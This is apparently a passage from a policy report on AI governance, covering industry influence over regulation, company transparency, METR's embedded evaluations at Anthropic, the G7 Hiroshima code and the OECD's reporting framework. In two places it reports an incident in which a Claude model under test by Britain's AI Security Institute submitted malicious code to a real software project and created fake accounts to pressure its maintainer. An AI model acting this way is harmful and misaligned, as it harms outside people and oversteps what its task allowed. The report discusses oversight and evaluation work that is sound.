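Frontier developers have joined the calls for regulation, so they may influence what the public asks for. In June the Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic had proposed an industry-wide slowdown. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

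Sacks's accusation fits the pattern that worried Stigler, since a large developer could afford safety requirements that would ruin a smaller rival. But the plan shows only what Amodei asked for, and Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires much more evidence than that.

Companies could also change how people understand the problem. Culpepper observes that when an issue becomes prominent, businesses compete to frame it, helped by journalists who value their expertise and quotable remarks. When a Swiss popular initiative proposed an inheritance tax, business associations described it as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. The press adopted the description, which helped turn voters against the tax. An AI developer might similarly present the safety testing it already does as the answer to most worries about AI. That could draw attention away from liability or competition law,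 which might cost it more.

The strongest version of this argument, that developers created the alarm, does not fit the polls well. By June 2026, Pew found more than five concerned Americans for every excited one, up from about two in 2021. Quinnipiac's March poll also predates that summer's calls for a slowdown. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, so they could have influenced opinion earlier. They are poor messengers, at least today, since Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

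The public does not simply repeat the developers' position either. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while Amodei opposes a general pause. The most popular answer, at 47%, was to slow down, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing development over stopping it. This preference is close to Amodei's view, but people could easily reach it without a company's influence.

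Developers could more plausibly steer the details of regulation. Although 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards, the question did not specify who would write the standards or what they would require. A developer could help write a lenient standard and then present it as what the public had requested. Olney thought a weak railway commission could serve a similar purpose.

### Who would organise the demand?

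In Mattli and Woods's account, concerned people also need an entrepreneur and a shared idea of what to ask for. Political parties could supply both, but neither major US party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the poll Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

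Campaign groups are trying to fill the gap, partly with money from the industry. In July Transformer reported that Amodei had given $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safety. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) The donation could make the group more reluctant to demand a rule that Anthropic opposes, though it does not prove that Amodei controls the group's positions. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a different kind of entrepreneur. They have technical knowledge and are willing to make public demands of their own industry, but they depend on the companies for their jobs.

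The campaigners disagree about what to ask for. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a dispute over GAAIA, a bill in the US Congress. For three years, the bill would stop states from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how companies deploy them. Some supporters of regulation think this is a fair trade for building up federal expertise. Others object that states could no longer strengthen their own safety laws, and that the bill might override some protections for children. In November the Center for AI Safety reported that safety advocates were also clashing over strategy.

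The wider public has even less in common. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who fear technology will make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. A worker afraid of redundancy, a family that does not want a data centre next door and a researcher worried about extinction can all tell a pollster that AI needs safeguards, but they would ask the OECD for different things and might not approach it at all. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, by contrast, governments could unite behind the simple idea that shipowners should pay.

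The letter *Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to a shared international demand. It asks for tools for pacing AI development, and these would need reliable ways to measure what models can do. The institute network works on such measurement. But the signatories addressed the letter to the US government, and their request is too general to give the network's staff much guidance on what to change in a testing method.

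### Scores for salience

As before, *met* is the worst score.

| Forum | Low salience | Main reason | What would improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Partly met | General news outlets cover AI at summits, but can do so without discussing the code | Parties or major newspapers arguing over what the code requires |
| OECD | Met | Alarm about AI has not visibly become attention to the OECD's texts | Legislators asking ministers about the company guidance |
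| Institute network | Met | The work is new and technical, and specialist headlines overlook it | News coverage of the testing guidance itself |

The G7's score has the best support because the Associated Press report shows both the attention the summit received and the limits of that attention. The other two scores are more tentative because they rest on indirect signs. The OECD's score could be too harsh if legislators who borrow its definitions also examine how it reached them. But they could just as easily debate the definition in their own bill and ignore the OECD.

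The network's score could change quickly after an accident. In July, a Claude model that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Britain coordinates the network, so a similar accident that did cause harm could lead journalists to ask what guidance the network gives on running such tests safely.

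## What outsiders can find out about frontier AI

People who want better rules for AI need to know what the models can do, how they fail and whether their safeguards work. They also need to know what rule-makers are about to decide.

Frontier developers control most of the information about their models. In late 2026 two of them agreed to give outside evaluators much more access, but the companies chose the evaluators and could remove material before publication.

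### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The scores cover the data and computing power that go into a model, the tests its developer runs, and what people do with it after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

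| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers ask about. But no company in the top group builds the most capable models. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

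Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. They were more willing to publish test results, but often gave too little detail for regulators or other outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

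The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of this. Much of the 2024 rise came from companies releasing new information in reports they wrote for the index, and in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added several companies. But some firms also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's fell by only 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

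The index measures how much companies disclose, not how much a regulator can learn. Someone worried about cyberattacks would probably rather have one test that outsiders can repeat than ten disclosures about usage policies.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the science. The second edition of that account, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

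The document is linked to two of the three forums. The OECD nominated a panel member and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, produced research for the document's scenarios of AI's future. Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to the institute network, helped run the secretariat. Officials in both forums therefore have an evidence summary that no developer wrote, and the public can read it too.

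Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, as did about 30 civil society organisations. This is a much better balance than Berman found among the observers at the food standards commission. The writers decided which comments to accept.

A more serious limitation is that the writers summarised existing research, so they could not know much more than it contained. Part of their evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from the AI companies' own security analyses. The companies are well placed to know because they can see how customers use their products. But if they all missed a type of attack, or chose not to report it, the writers would have trouble finding out. Information capture can happen this way even if no company changes the draft.

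Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A developer can exploit this by asking for more evidence before any rule is made while withholding some of the relevant evidence.

An annual document also goes out of date quickly. According to the February edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, a committee that spent a year drafting a rule would be relying on a figure about a third of the current one by the time it finished.

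### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

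METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

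They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable if one fears a race between AI companies, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason.

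The evaluators still told the public something new. Anthropic had stated in a public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anyone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

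METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. A legislator could use this finding to ask Anthropic how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

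Redactions do not always hide important information. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which its staff could use each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to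 give evaluators the same level of access as employees.

### Is a trusted inspector enough?

Financial auditors already work in a similar way. They see a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors rely on without reading every invoice. If that works for banks, perhaps the public does not need to see the evidence about AI either.

The comparison is weak because accountants have agreed standards for what an opinion means. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an auditor to verify. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, and people who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether another expert would have reached a different verdict. This is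 a practical problem at Anthropic, where METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI campaigners who have only a verdict on a model's safety are at a disadvantage when a forum starts to discuss thresholds. Suppose a tyre manufacturer lets an inspector into its laboratory, and the inspector is allowed to say that the tyre is safe enough but not the speed at which it burst. Drivers are better off than if they had only the manufacturer's word. But a motoring association that wants a stricter standard doesn't know which speed to ask for, and the manufacturer's engineers do.

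### How companies shape what others know

Firms can also influence which facts people look for. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues asked their 17 interviewees which of 15 mechanisms of industry influence mattered most in American AI policy. The most common answers were as follows.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
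| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding some facts and promoting others | 9 |

One interviewee cited GPT-4 as an example of information management, because OpenAI disclosed less about it than about earlier models. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said companies like to argue about technical details because they know the figures better and are better able to produce them. Officials who accept debate on these terms may come to depend on the industry to settle it.

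These counts show how many experts thought a mechanism was important, which is weak evidence of how well it works. The researchers also gave interviewees a list of mechanisms, so some people may have mentioned one only because it was on the list. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

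Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for industry influence in 100 news articles. Two people independently labelled each article using the researchers' list of 27 mechanisms, which ranged from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. After settling disagreements over the labels, the researchers identified 249 instances of these mechanisms. They also found that 49 of the articles contained arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

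The researchers chose 25 of the articles from a collection they had built around regulation and capture. They drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the smaller sample but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the total of 249 is weak evidence of how common these practices are. Reuters may also under-report lobbying, since much of it happens in private.

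The two annotators also found it hard to agree on which mechanisms applied to an article. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one of the same for another 44, and none of the same for the other 35. Several of the mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, may be breaking a rule it had no part in shaping.

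Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether these practices affected any regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger conclusion than a count of news reports can support.

Neither study shows that a policy changed because of industry influence. Wei and colleagues recorded what informed people believed, and Birhane and colleagues recorded what journalists wrote. Commain's work on Basel III came closer to testing whether influence changed policy, but repeating it for a G7 text would require access to the drafts.

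Both studies are still useful for deciding where to look for influence. If agenda-setting matters as much as the interviewees thought, a researcher who studied only formal comments on a published draft would miss most of it.

### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Formal comments have the advantage of being public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

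Companies cited less in their comments than other organisations did, which is evidence against the idea that they were using the comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Comments from civil society groups and universities had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they sent only 709 comments, about 27% of the total.

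This suggests that outsiders can bring plenty of evidence to an official process when they know about it, but it is much weaker evidence that regulators are safe from information capture. A developer can describe an internal test in a comment without citing anything, and that description may influence an official more than ten academic references. The developer can also explain the test at a private meeting, which would not appear in the data. Trade associations make the data harder to interpret, because they often represent the same firms but cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did.

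Organisations of all kinds also cited their own work. Thirty-eight of them, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating a long list of references as independent confirmation, whoever sends it.

Tran and colleagues do not know what effect this evidence had on the regulators. They also left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so their results are about organisations with the time to write at length. These are much like the groups that Mattli and Woods think ordinary people need as allies.

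### Who pays for independent knowledge?

Outsiders are arguably catching up. Academics run the transparency index, governments support an international review of the science, public institutes test models, and METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic. None of this existed ten years ago, and the drivers in the tyre example have nothing comparable.

Funding threatens outsiders' independence less than one might expect. Birhane's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, lists five foundations and funds as supporters, none of them an AI developer. Foundations have their own aims, but these don't usually include profiting from weak AI rules. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the recent assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

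Jobs may create a subtler form of dependence. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, started work at Google in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions, so there is no reason to distrust the result. But moves like this can create the kind of technical elite networks Lall described in finance, as researchers and the companies they study come to draw on the same small group of experts.

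Access is a bigger problem than funding for the independence of outside evaluators. METR can refuse Anthropic's money, but it can't study Anthropic's internal data without Anthropic's permission. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

METR's publications so far show little sign of this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. For that work, METR's staff had read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The November disagreement about the warning threshold is further evidence of independence. However, these examples come from one evaluator and one company, and a developer with more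 to hide could decline to invite any evaluator.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This would remove much of the auditors' incentive to please the developers they audit. But the fee scheme would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide might stay out.

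The proposal's supporting claim that AI safety rests entirely on companies' own tests and company-selected assessors is slightly too strong. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models. But government testers generally need a developer's consent to see a model before release, so public funding alone does not solve the access problem.

### Knowing what a forum is about to decide

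Good evidence is of limited use to people who do not know when to present it, as small banks found with Basel II. A policy executive at a European think tank similarly told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage in AI policymaking may be the one before a proposal exists, because it determines what the draft looks like, and that powerful companies could be more involved in that stage than anyone else.

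The G7 gives some notice. In May its digital ministers promised talks on risk assessment, and anyone who read that could have started to prepare an argument. But a general promise of talks is much less useful than a timetable or a draft, and each new presidency can change the priorities. AI executives had a better opportunity at Evian in June, when they could ask the leaders directly what they planned to do next.

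The OECD's agenda should be easier to follow because its projects run for years. A group that missed the original negotiations over its AI principles, for instance, could reasonably have expected a revision. The institute network is too new to have such a history. Its July guidance came with a discussion of open questions in AI measurement, which gives specialists some idea of what its members may work on next. Non-specialists would find it hard to tell which of those questions might later affect a law.

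### Scores for outside information

As with salience, *met* is the worst score. The reasons for the score cover both the evidence about models and the notice a forum gives of its plans.

| Forum | Scarce outside information | Main reason | What would improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Met | It has no research staff, and its code relies on companies' reports about themselves | Independent checks on those reports, and a public timetable for revising the code |
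| OECD | Partly met | It does research of its own, but also supports a framework based on company reports | Regular use of independent test results, including results that embarrass a company |
| Institute network | Partly met | Its members test models themselves, but usually depend on developers for access | A legal right to test models and publish the results |

The G7's score is the most debatable. Several members have their own AI institutes, and their negotiators could use what those institutes learn. If they do so routinely, *partly met* would be a fairer score. But the G7 itself has no staff to collect this knowledge and pass it from one presidency to the next, so a negotiator who needs a fact quickly may well ask a developer.

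The institute network has the best information of the three, since its members employ people who can examine a model and recognise a misleading test result. Britain's institute also published a critical account of the July incident in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. But if developers stopped cooperating, the members would soon fall behind, and the network's score would drop to *met* even if its procedures stayed the same.

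## Access and oversight at the G7 and the OECD

A group with good evidence and knowledge of a forum's plans still needs a way to take part, and someone outside the forum must be able to check the result. At the G7, the host decides which outsiders to invite. Access is easier at the OECD because it recognises bodies that represent business, workers and civil society. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct, and the OECD helps to monitor it.

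### How the G7 produces a text

The country that holds the G7 presidency proposes the topics and chairs the meetings. On AI, officials from the member governments negotiate in a digital and technology working group, and then ministers or leaders approve the text. The OECD's staff supply some of the research. In September 2023, G7 digital ministers welcomed an OECD report on generative AI that the staff had written with input from the G7 working group.

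The G7 publishes its finished statements, but usually not its drafts or any record of which government asked for what. Outsiders can send recommendations to the presidency before each summit through recognised "engagement groups", including Business 7, Labour 7 and Civil 7. None of these groups has a seat in the negotiations, and the governments do not have to reply. Formally, employers therefore have no more access than trade unions or charities, but the host government can invite anyone it likes to a meeting, so access in practice depends largely on its choices.

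The Hiroshima process also has two wider groups of supporters. Japan launched a Friends Group for governments in May 2024, and a Partners' Community for organisations followed in February 2025. By March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 countries and regions and the Partners' Community had 38 organisations, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that is itself a partner. CAIDP names 32 partners, of which 20 are companies. The partners help governments put the code into practice and encourage developers to report on it. They had no role as partners in writing the code, because the G7 adopted it more than a year before the community existed.

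### The Hiroshima code from draft to adoption

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and adopted the code on 30 October. The main public consultation took up one week of those five months.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leaders launch the process | G7 governments |
| 7 September | Ministers welcome the OECD's report and promise to consult outsiders | G7 governments, with OECD staff |
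| 13 October | Ministers release draft principles, and the European Commission opens a survey on them | Anyone |
| 20 October | The survey closes | Anyone, until that day |
| 30 October | Leaders adopt the principles and the code | G7 governments |

The European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* shows that the ministers had agreed on the draft before they asked for comments. Covington, a law firm, noted that the G7 intended to compile the code only after the survey. People could therefore comment on the general principles, but the survey did not include the more detailed text that companies would later report on.

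A company with a policy department could respond to eleven principles within a week, but a trade union federation that has to consult its members in several countries would struggle even to agree on a position in that time.

The survey asked useful questions. According to Wiggin, another law firm, it asked which organisations the principles should cover, whether any principle was missing, and how to monitor compliance. But the answers informed only the European Union's position in the negotiations. Other governments would hear a respondent's good point about American developers only if the EU chose to raise it. Other members may have consulted people at home less visibly.

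On 19 October, a day before the survey closed, Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023) carried a Japanese newspaper's report that the G7 had agreed in principle on guidelines with 11 items. These are probably the 11 principles ministers had released six days earlier, so the story may only describe the agreement that preceded the survey. Either way, the governments had settled the outline before they could read all the replies, so respondents faced the disadvantage Lall describes for groups that arrive after the first draft.

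Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, proposed an extra principle on involving affected communities in the governance and oversight of AI systems (Davies, *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*). The code that the G7 leaders adopted has 11 actions on matters such as identifying risks, securing models and labelling AI-generated content, but none is mainly about involving affected communities.

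One failed proposal is weak evidence of a closed process, since any consultation produces more suggestions than the final text can include. The lack of a duty to give reasons is more serious, because a group whose proposal fails may never find out whether the governments rejected it or whether anyone outside the Commission read it.

Developers' role in the early drafting is hard to establish. In their September statement, the ministers named industry among the groups they still planned to consult, alongside academia and civil society, which suggests that companies had not yet had a formal role. However, the published record would not include private conversations between companies and their governments, which would have mattered most before 13 October.

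When the G7 leaders adopted the two documents, they promised to keep them fit for purpose. They let the governments decide when to review the documents and whom to consult.

### The lunch at Evian

The companies had much more visible access in June 2026, when their chief executives joined the leaders for a working lunch at the Evian summit. The French president's office drew up the guest list, and President Emmanuel Macron personally invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026).

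The theme of the lunch was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. The Associated Press reported that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were due to attend, together with the heads of six smaller firms: Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list included at least one company from every G7 country. Such a list would not discourage governments from defending their national champions in AI, the way bank regulators did in Basel.

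Most of the companies said little beforehand. OpenAI expected to discuss the opportunities and threats of advanced AI, and Anthropic and Google confirmed only that their executives would attend. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the company wanted to extend its partnerships to all the G7 countries, and there is nothing improper about seeking customers at a summit. However, the leaders were hearing about the safe deployment of AI from people who make money by deploying it, and Constantin notes that two of the three largest companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

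No civil society body appears to have had comparable access. The Associated Press names companies and guest governments at the lunch, including India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil, but no charity, trade union or consumer group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) does not mention one either. Reporters might have overlooked a little-known organisation when Altman was present, so these omissions do not prove that none attended. However, an organisation that had met seven heads of government would have had good reason to publicise it. Three weeks later, the United Nations' first AI dialogue in Geneva included civil society groups as well as companies and all 193 member states.

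The leaders' written conclusions contain little about how companies should follow the code. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations at Evian, including one on protecting children online, but that none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The omission is surprising because the OECD had launched a new version of the code's reporting framework in Paris less than three weeks earlier. Several companies that report under the framework were represented at Evian. The leaders may have asked them about it over lunch, but voters have no minutes that would show whether they did.

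### Who takes part at the OECD

Committees of officials from the member governments do most of the OECD's policy work. For AI, the main one is the Digital Policy Committee, which has a working party on AI governance. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, does research and prepares drafts. The committees negotiate and approve the drafts, and a major text such as the AI Principles also goes to the council of ambassadors.

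Four advisory bodies bring in outsiders:

- Business at OECD, also known as BIAC, speaks for employers;
- the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) speaks for workers;
- the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) covers digital policy;
- OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, covers the conduct of multinational companies.

Bodies such as OECD Watch and TUAC can put their case to officials while an OECD text is still changing, which nobody outside the governments can count on at the G7. OECD Watch describes sending a delegation to three meetings at the OECD's headquarters and holding separate talks with several governments. TUAC co-hosted a discussion of AI at a meeting of the OECD's ministers. The governments still make the decisions, and an adviser cannot block a text.

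Business has organised itself to match the OECD's structure. Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee* describes the employers' committee for digital policy and points out that the OECD advises the G7 and the G20. A group that persuades the OECD's staff may therefore influence a G7 text without attending a summit. Trade unions can use the same route if they have enough people who know about AI.

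The OECD also sets up expert groups. According to its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), the group on risk and accountability has more than 100 members from governments, civil society, workers' organisations, and large and small companies. Those are the right categories, but the guidance does not give the number of members from each, and ten union representatives in a group of a hundred would be in a much weaker position than forty.

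### What access achieved for the unions

The same guidance is a good test of how much access matters. In May 2024 ministers told the Digital Policy Committee to prepare practical advice on applying the AI Principles. The guidance built on the expert group's work, and all four advisory bodies reviewed and commented on it. The Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee oversaw the project together and approved the result on 26 January 2026. The process was longer and more open than the one that produced the Hiroshima code.

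In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, complains that the OECD's guidance explains how a company should look for harm but doesn't discuss the particular harms that AI does to workers. TUAC had wanted concrete examples that unions could compare with an employer's practices. It also objects that the guidance limits the role of affected people to being informed and consulted, and leaves out collective bargaining.

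OECD Watch lobbied for two years for a stronger text, and its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* makes a similar complaint, that the guidance does not list the risks to human rights and the environment. It still calls the guidance useful, partly because the guidance asks companies to engage with people their systems affect and to help remedy harm, which many other AI standards neglect. The OECD also plans to publish worked examples for particular risks, so the critics have another chance to get some of what they wanted.

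TUAC's criticism goes slightly too far. The guidance tells companies to keep workers at the centre of their thinking and to prefer uses of AI that support human work over those that replace it. This at least acknowledges that people can lose their jobs to AI. But the advice is too general to help a warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to set the pace of work, and TUAC is right that an example would have helped.

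The unions have done better in the past. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"* welcomed the original AI Principles of 2019, which called for a fair transition for workers and for dialogue between employers and unions. Organised critics can therefore influence a text through the OECD's advisory system, but not reliably. People with no organisation to represent them depend on one of the four bodies taking up their concern.

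### How reporting under the code works

The Hiroshima code calls for developers to report publicly on what their systems can do and how they manage risk. In March 2024 the G7's ministers, meeting under Italy's presidency, decided they needed a way to monitor whether companies were following the code, and the working group asked the OECD to develop one.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire under the working group's supervision, with the help of a task force. In *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the OECD lists the 17 organisations that took part:

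| Type | Members of the task force |
|---|---|
| Companies (14) | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, OpenText |
| Research and testing institutes (2) | German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national metrology laboratory |
| Non-profit (1) | SaferAI |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the framework as a collaboration with governments, the private sector, academia, civil society and research institutions. Nearly every category had at least one contributor, but companies made up 82% of the task force (slightly less if Google and Google DeepMind count as one), and the list includes no trade union or consumer group. This is close to what Berman calls representational capture.

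The OECD then tested the draft. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that 20 organisations from ten countries took part between July and September 2024. They included developers, start-ups, universities, and firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services. The G7 governments saw the results on 18 September. When the framework opened in February 2025, the OECD (2025) called some of the largest developers "instrumental" in the pilot.

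The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as risk assessment, security, internal governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. An organisation that wants to take part fills it in online, and decides how much detail to give and whether to write about one model or the whole company. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and invites it to update them each year.

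The OECD states on its reports page that it does not review, screen or verify submissions before publishing them. Participants can use a brand to show that they have reported, but the OECD warns that the brand does not certify compliance with the code or endorse their practices.

Suppose a tyre manufacturer fills in a similar form. When asked whether it tests its tyres at high speed, it says that testing is central to its culture and links to its website, but doesn't give the speed, the number of tyres tested or how many burst. The OECD would publish this answer next to a rival's 60 pages of test results, and both manufacturers could use the brand.

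The published procedure contains no penalty for a poor report. The OECD does not rank reports, and the G7 has no sanction for a company that reports badly or not at all. A journalist, customer or campaigner can read the report and complain, which might embarrass the company. This pressure has some value, but it depends on public attention and outside information, which are scarce for this code.

### Who reports, and what they say

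By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both rounds. These totals count two unnamed entries as Google's because they appear where Google does on other lists. Participants range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to small consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Which companies are missing from the list matters more than how many are on it. Meta and xAI are both missing, although Meta helped design the questionnaire. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had reported in the first round. Amazon reported in 2025 and pledged in May to publish a 2026 report, but had not done so by the end of November.

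*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) presents preliminary findings from the first 20 submissions. The OECD concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, such as adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Some developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards.

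The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post about the analysis, also reports that companies selling to other businesses disclosed much of their information only in contracts. Watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content were still uncommon, and organisations engaged less with civil society than with governments and universities. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had helped their technical, legal and executive staff work together, a benefit that does not depend on outsiders reading the answers.

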